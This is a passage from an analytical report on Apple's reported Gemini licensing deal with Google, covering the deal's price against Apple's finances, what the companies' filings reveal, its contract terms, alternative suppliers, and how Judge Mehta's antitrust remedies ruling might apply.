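The reported price is close to negligible for Apple. Apple (2026) gave its revenue for fiscal 2026 as $479 billion, or $1 billion roughly every 18 hours. The table compares the reported price with that revenue and with three other annual amounts. The Google Cloud amount is its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, $30.71 billion, multiplied by four.

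| Compared with | Annual amount | $1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's revenue, fiscal 2026 | $479 billion | 1 ÷ 479 = 0.21% |
| Apple's research and development, fiscal 2026 | $45.8 billion | 1 ÷ 45.8 = 2.2% |
| Google Cloud's revenue at its latest quarterly rate | $122.8 billion | 1 ÷ 122.8 = 0.81% |
| Google's search payments to Apple | About $20 billion | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% |

Apple has about 2.5 billion active devices, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so the reported price of $1 billion a year comes to $0.40 per device. Many of those devices are too old or too simple to run Apple Intelligence, and Apple does not say how many can. If a quarter of all active devices could, the price would be $1.60 a year per capable device, still a tiny fraction of the price of an iPhone.

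Under the two companies' search deal, Google pays Apple around $20 billion a year, according to both heise and MacRumors. At that rate, Google covers Apple's reported annual payment for Gemini in about 18 days and is the net payer by about $19 billion a year. Even Munster's figure of $5 billion for the whole Gemini contract equals only three months of search payments, a comparison Pixel Envy made in slightly vaguer terms.

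The $20 billion figure is approximate. heise and MacRumors do not give a year for it, and AppleInsider's *Google's AI search monetization failure is costing Apple revenue* (2026) reported in November that the search deal had become slightly less lucrative. A US court has also limited the deal's terms. But the search payments would have to fall by 95 percent to equal the reported Gemini fee.

A fairer way to judge whether Apple got a bargain is to compare the price with the cost of building a similar model alone. Nobody outside Apple knows that cost, but its rivals' spending gives a sense of the scale. Apple's capital spending, on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, fell from $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025 to $9 billion in fiscal 2026. MacDailyNews reports that Alphabet spent more than five times the 2026 figure in a single quarter. According to MacRumors, a former Apple executive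 told the Financial Times that Apple needed the Google deal because it had chosen not to invest in AI as heavily as its competitors.

That comparison makes Apple look somewhat better than it should. Alphabet builds data centers for its own products and thousands of cloud customers, while Apple needs computing only for itself. Apple also pays for some of its AI through rent and licenses, which do not count as capital spending. Its research and development costs rose 32 percent in fiscal 2026, which Apple attributed in its annual report mainly to infrastructure, including AI investments, and to staff.

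### Traces in the companies' filings

Apple's annual report for fiscal 2026 does not identify the agreement. Cape Fear Advisors found that Apple named none of its cloud providers and that neither company's filings named the other. Apple added a warning to investors that its AI business "depends on access to sufficient compute capacity" and that it relies on outside cloud companies. Apple named Google Cloud in June when it extended PCC there, so Sean (2026) goes too far in writing in *What Does Apple Do?* that Apple has still not named the cloud that runs Siri AI.

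The most obvious place to look for a payment to Google is Apple's note on unconditional purchase obligations, which are purchases Apple has committed to but not yet recorded on its balance sheet. According to Apple's fiscal 2024 report, excerpted in edgar.tools' *Commitments, Contingencies and Supply Concentrations*, these consist mainly of supplier arrangements, licensed intellectual property and content, and distribution rights. The total includes only commitments with more than a year remaining. It could include a multi-year minimum payment to Google, but it could also include film and sports rights. The totals for the December 2025 and March 2026 quarters come from opencapital.sh, a site that compiles company data.

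| End of period | Apple's purchase commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $11.2 billion | edgar.tools |
| September 2025 | $13.3 billion | Cape Fear Advisors |
| December 2025 | $33.2 billion | opencapital.sh |
| March 2026 | $27.7 billion | opencapital.sh |
| September 2026 | $24.8 billion | Cape Fear Advisors |

Apple's commitments rose by $19.9 billion, from $13.3 billion to $33.2 billion, in the quarter before the announcement. Bloomberg reported that the companies were finalizing their agreement during that quarter, so it may account for some of the rise. Five years at the reported $1 billion a year would explain only about a quarter of it. If the whole rise came from Google and covered four or five years, Apple would be paying about $4 billion to $5 billion a year, far more than anyone has reported. Apple must have signed other large contracts that quarter, or the reported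 price is much too low, or both. The Google agreement may not be in the total at all, because the quarter ended on December 27 and Apple could have signed after that.

Apple's payments for Gemini may also show up in its licensed intangible assets, which are rights it has licensed from others. These assets rose from $16.1 billion to $29.6 billion during fiscal 2026. Cape Fear Advisors spread the $13.5 billion increase over four to five years and got roughly $3 billion a year, about three times the reported price of Gemini. The firm attributed the gap partly to the $1 billion figure understating the arrangement and partly to other licenses.

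Only the second half of that conclusion is safe. Apple doesn't say what any of these licenses are for, so the increase would look the same whether Gemini cost exactly $1 billion a year or wasn't in the category at all. These numbers are also easy to misread, as Cape Fear Advisors' correction shows. The newsletter wrote in July that Apple's quarterly charge for using up its intangible assets had jumped from about $160 million to $833 million, which looked like the start of a large new license. The annual report showed that the older licenses had been costing Apple close to $1 billion a quarter all along. The newsletter had been tracking a running total that also falls when Apple removes expired licenses.

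The increase in research spending doesn't isolate payments to Google either. Apple's *10Q Q1 2026 as filed* reports $10.9 billion in research and development spending for the quarter that ended on December 27, 2025, up 32 percent from $8.3 billion a year earlier. Spending was therefore already growing at the full-year rate before the announcement. Some of the money could have gone toward the model that Google had reportedly been training for Apple since August 2025, but Apple does not break the amount down.

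Even if all of the $1 billion Apple pays went to answering requests, the cost would be hard to spot in its results. In the same December quarter, Services had revenue of $30 billion and a cost of sales of $7 billion, for a gross margin of 76.5 percent. An extra $250 million in costs would lower the margin to 75.7 percent, and ordinary changes in Apple's other services could hide a drop of that size. Rijo notes that on the November call, neither Ternus nor Parekh said what Siri AI's servers cost or how much of the work runs on Google's infrastructure.

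Alphabet's figures are even less helpful. A $5 billion commitment would be 1.1 percent of Google Cloud's $462 billion backlog at the end of March 2026. If Apple signed before the end of December, its commitment was already in the earlier $240 billion total and did not contribute to the increase that followed. Any use of Google's chips beyond the committed minimum would never appear in the backlog, only in revenue after Google delivered it.

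## How long the agreement lasts and how far it binds each side

Apple and Google call their collaboration "multi-year" but have not said when it began, when it ends, whether either company can renew it or how either can leave. Kahn and Nolan listed its duration among the unanswered questions a day after the announcement. The press reports on the price do not give a term either.

The exit terms may matter more than the length of the agreement. If Google could stop running the servers for Cloud Pro, Apple's most capable model, on 90 days' notice, Apple would have three months to move the model to other data centers or do without it. With two years' notice, Apple could train and test a replacement first, and most users might never notice the change. Such a contract would normally also settle how the price changes at renewal and what Apple may do with the models it made using Gemini after the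 agreement ends. The companies have not disclosed any of these terms.

### Apple's other suppliers

Kahn and Nolan wrote, without giving a source, that the partnership is not exclusive. Apple's dealings with other companies are consistent with this.

Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since 2024, and Apple said in January that it would keep this integration. OpenAI had never supplied the model underneath Siri, so CRN Asia's *Why did Apple ditch OpenAI for Google* overstates the change when it describes OpenAI as losing default integration on more than two billion Apple devices. But OpenAI's role probably became less valuable, since the new Siri can answer many general questions that the old one had to pass on. OpenAI may also have to share that role with the rival chatbots that iOS 27 was reported to allow.

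Apple has also opened the Foundation Models framework, the software that lets apps use Apple's models, to competing models. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, the framework now works with any language model whose provider follows Apple's protocol, such as Claude or Gemini. An app can switch models during a session, so a travel app could use Apple's on-device model to sort someone's bookings and then use Claude to plan the trip. Google has no special position in this framework. However, the framework covers only developers' own apps, so Apple could offer it even if it had promised Google that Siri would use only Gemini.

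For current events, Apple pays news publishers directly. In August, *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access* (Mendes, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was seeking multiyear deals worth up to nine figures. Apple later announced agreements with several publishers. Two people familiar with the deals told The Information that Apple pays publishers from a dedicated pool of money, according to how much Siri AI uses their work (*Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*). These payments support Craig Federighi's statement that Siri does not get its knowledge from Google Search. Google's technology helps Apple's models read and summarize articles, but Apple obtains the articles elsewhere.

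### Google's other customers

Google can sell Gemini to Apple's competitors and already does. Joux (2026) reports in *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* that Gemini is built into Google's Android operating system and is a default app on Samsung's phones. Joux adds that including the iPhone puts Gemini on nearly every high-end smartphone outside China.

Neither company has said that Google must refuse Samsung an equally good custom model, and Google's own Pixel phones compete directly with the iPhone. If Siri AI turns out better than the assistants on Samsung and Pixel phones, the difference will therefore have to come from Apple's own training, its access to personal data on the device and its control of the operating system.

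### What Apple would keep if the agreement ended

Apple could keep much of what it has already built. The table assumes that Apple retains the legal right to use its current models.

| What Apple uses now | Without Google |
|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core and Core Advanced | Keep running on users' devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud and the image model | Keep running on Apple's chips |
| Cloud Pro | Needs new servers |
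| Siri's System Orchestrator, personal index and World Knowledge Service | Remain Apple's own |
| New versions of Gemini to learn from | Lost |
| Training time on TPUs | Lost, unless a separate contract covers it |

Apple probably secured the right to keep using the device models, because they are on a very large number of phones and removing them would disable features people bought the phones for. But a license could let Apple keep the existing versions while forbidding it to train new ones from them. Apple's position is weakest for Cloud Pro, which may contain Gemini's own weights.

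Replacing Google's computers would be slow but possible. Apple designed its training software for public clouds in general, so it could move its training to Nvidia's chips, though it would have to adapt and retest a lot of code. Cloud Pro already runs on Nvidia's GPUs, which many companies rent out. The security around those GPUs is harder to move because PCC in Google's data centers relies partly on Google's Titan chip. Apple would need another company's equivalent, or its own, before it could make the same privacy promises elsewhere. The host software that Apple and Google built is open source, which should save some work.

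Losing Gemini as a teacher would hurt Apple more gradually. Siri would work as well as before at first, but Apple would have to train its next generation of models without Gemini's outputs while rivals kept improving. Apple could look for another teacher, but it would need to negotiate special permission, as it apparently did with Google, because AI companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

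### Apple's plans to replace Gemini

Apple has not publicly named a replacement for Gemini. The evidence that it wants one is the trillion-parameter model it was reportedly testing in 2025, Tim Cook's remark about continuing to do "some of our own stuff," and its growing use of Google's chips for pre-training.

Joux argues that Apple made the agreement to gain time to develop its own AI. Hamza Mudassir, the Cambridge strategy lecturer, similarly told Kahn and Nolan that the partnership lets Apple work on compressing models and improving their architecture while getting Wall Street "off its back." Apple would ideally have a model that runs entirely on an iPhone and is as good as those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One obstacle may be the power such models use and the heat they produce.

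Apple's history supports both sides. Kahn and Nolan note that it relied on partners for chips before designing its own. Joux cites a less encouraging example, Apple Maps, which Apple launched in 2012 to stop relying on Google Maps. The app was so poor at first that Apple had to apologize. But Apple kept working on it until it was usable, so even this example shows that Apple will accept years of trouble to stop depending on Google. In search, however, Apple never tried to replace Google.

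Google's search payments to Apple are a worrying precedent. Gadget Hacks reports that the court in the US case against Google found that the revenue-sharing deal had reduced Apple's motivation to build a search engine, and that Bloomberg Law asked whether the same could happen with AI. But the incentives differ, because launching a search engine would have put about $20 billion a year from Google at risk, while replacing Gemini would end Apple's reported payments of $1 billion a year.

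That saving is still too small to justify building a leading model, which probably costs far more. Apple's reason to build one would have to be control over an important part of its products. Apple will most likely replace Gemini gradually, using Google's model to train its own until one of its large models is nearly as good.

### The search ruling and its one-year limit

Apple and Google announced their multi-year agreement five weeks after a US judge limited some of Google's contracts, including some for Gemini, to one year. Whether this limit applies to the Apple agreement depends on details of the wording.

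In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google had handled about 90 percent of US search queries for years, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. It had protected that share through exclusive agreements with Apple and other companies that distributed its search engine.

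In his remedies ruling of September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may not require a partner to keep one of these products in place for more than a year to receive a share of revenue. It also may not stop a partner from distributing a competing AI product at the same time. Picker (2025) reprints Mehta's summary of the ruling in *Antitrust*.

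AI was barely part of the original case. Mehta included it because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, and he did not want Google to use the same tactics again. Google asked for looser rules that would have let it, for example, license Google Maps only to companies that also distributed Gemini. Mehta rejected the request in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which he issued with the final judgment on December 5.

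Google also proposed multi-year contracts that partners could leave every year without paying a fee. Mehta insisted instead that the contracts end after a year. He had found that Google's partners commonly renewed without seriously considering an alternative, and competitors would know from a fixed end date when to prepare a bid. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) described the result as a yearly renegotiation of any contract that makes Google's search engine or AI app the default.

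### Why Apple's agreement may fall outside the limit

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets a one-year limit on agreements that require a partner to distribute, use or license a "Google GenAI Product" in the United States, or that make something of value conditional on its doing so. The term covers any software, service or feature that Google offers, that uses generative AI, and that has "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics" among its main functions. The judgment gives the Gemini app as an example.

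Siri AI fits the general description, but Apple makes it, using technology Google supplies, and offers it under Apple's name. On this reading, Siri AI is a third-party product, which the judgment defines as one that Google does not own. The ruling was meant to give such products a better chance. Samsung's arrangement differs because Samsung puts Google's own Gemini app on its phones.

Mehta also narrowed the government's proposed definition, partly to exclude the AI in products such as Google Photos and Gmail. He was concerned with products that people consult for information.

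The direction of payment also favors Apple and Google. One clause restricts what Google may give Apple for making a Google product the default in Safari, Siri or Spotlight. But under the Gemini agreement, Apple reportedly pays Google, and Siri AI does not open a Google assistant.

There is some case for the opposite reading, however. "Software" and "service" are broad words, and Mehta rejected Google's narrower definitions partly because they might have covered only apps that people use on their phones. A Gemini model that Google built so that Apple could answer general questions might count as software offered by Google. The judgment also defines "anything of value" to include favorable license terms and technical support. If Google gave Apple a discount on condition that it use Gemini in Siri, the one-year limit could apply even though Apple pays Google. This argument is weak for the four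 models that Apple refined on Gemini's outputs, but stronger for Cloud Pro if it is a further-trained Gemini model.

If the limit did apply, the agreement would have to end within a year of its signing. A yearly right to leave would not satisfy the limit, since Mehta rejected that idea. Reaching the agreement before the judgment took effect on February 3, 2026 would not exempt it either, because Google may not "maintain" such agreements. The companies' lawyers must have considered this, and both companies still publicly called the collaboration "multi-year", so they evidently believe the limit does not cover it. Their reading is the better one, especially for the four refined models, but it remains an interpretation.

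Another rule in the judgment probably does apply. Google may not give a device maker anything of value on condition that the company not develop, use or distribute a competitor's GenAI product on devices sold in the United States. This rule does not depend on whether Gemini, as Apple uses it, counts as a Google product, because access to Gemini is itself valuable. Google therefore probably cannot require Apple to drop ChatGPT or stop working on its own assistant. It is less clear whether Google could require Apple to use only Gemini models underneath Siri, because a bare model such as Claude may not count as a "product" either.

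### Appeals and regulators

The judgment runs for six years, until February 2032, unless the courts change it. Google filed notice of its appeal on January 16, 2026, four days after announcing the agreement with Apple. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argued for Google that people use its search engine because they want to, and that the court had discounted testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose Google for its quality.

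The US government and the states have also appealed, because they think Mehta was too lenient. They want the appeals court to stop Google from paying for default placement altogether. Otherwise, the states argue, Google can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, also defends the decision to include AI products. Apple, Samsung and OpenAI are among the many outside parties that have filed briefs. The court had not scheduled oral argument by October 21. Google and the Justice Department jointly asked it to hold the hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

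If Google wins on the AI provisions, that would remove both the doubt over the length of Apple's agreement and the rule that probably protects Apple's freedom to use competitors. If the government wins a payment ban, Apple could lose its search revenue from Google. The ban would presumably not affect Apple's payments for Gemini, so Apple would pay Google more than it receives.

Gadget Hacks reported in an undated article that no regulator had challenged the Gemini agreement itself, though regulators sometimes investigate for months before saying so. Siri AI has been delayed in the European Union, but Apple blames the EU's rules for large platforms rather than its agreement with Google.

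Joux thinks that the partnership could look anticompetitive, but that the companies considered the risk small because the US case had validated their search partnership in 2025. "Validated" overstates the outcome, since Judge Mehta found the exclusive search agreements illegal and then let the payments continue under new limits. Joux may still be right about how the companies judged the risk.

### The concern about Google's power

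Within hours of the January announcement, Elon Musk wrote, "This seems like an unreasonable concentration of power for Google," adding that Google also has Android and Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Google and Apple's Gemini deal raises questions about AI market control*. Musk was running a competing AI company, xAI, but his objection still deserves an answer because few companies have ever supplied important technology to both of the world's main phone operating systems while owning one of them.

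The best reply is that this agreement does not give Google the data that made its search deals so powerful. Exclusive placement in search sent Google far more queries than its competitors received. Google used that data to improve its results, which attracted more users and brought in still more data. Joux fears the same will happen here, writing that Gemini will have access to iPhone users' queries. But if PCC works as Apple describes, Google cannot read those queries and gains no data from Siri's users.

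Google does not control the product either. Analysts interviewed for Tom's Guide's *Apple is not throwing in the AI towel with Google deal* said Apple builds its own systems on top of Gemini and can still make Siri different from other assistants. Kahn and Nolan suggested in January that the bigger benefit to Google might be access to about 1.5 billion iPhone users, perhaps with a share of revenue from purchases made through Siri and eventually with the Gemini app preinstalled. Neither company has announced either arrangement. The one-year limit would also apply much more clearly to a contract to preinstall the app.

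This answers most of Musk's objection, but Google still gains revenue, prestige and a large customer for its chips, while its AI competitors lose the chance to supply Siri. If Gemini has a bias or a recurring error, Apple's models could also learn it, and people might encounter it on both iPhones and Android phones.

Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, makes a different criticism, that Apple risks giving a competitor leverage by relying on it too much. Google could use that leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. If Anthropic still offered its reported starting price of $1.5 billion a year, Google could raise its own price from $1 billion to $1.5 billion before Apple would save money by switching. Google could charge even more if Apple included the cost of moving. It might also give its own phones the newest models first, unless the contract forbids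 it.

Apple can reply that Google also depends on it. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, and the judgment now requires them to renegotiate that deal every year. If Google treated Apple badly over Gemini, it would risk a much larger business. The judgment also bars Google from making its Safari payments conditional on Apple making a Google AI product the default in Siri. Apple has already compared several suppliers, still uses Claude internally, and could keep running most of its current models without Google.

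Olson's criticism is still the stronger of the two. Google has little power over what Siri does today but considerable power over how quickly Siri improves, and it hosts the model that handles the hardest requests. That power will shrink only if Apple trains a large model good enough to replace Gemini.
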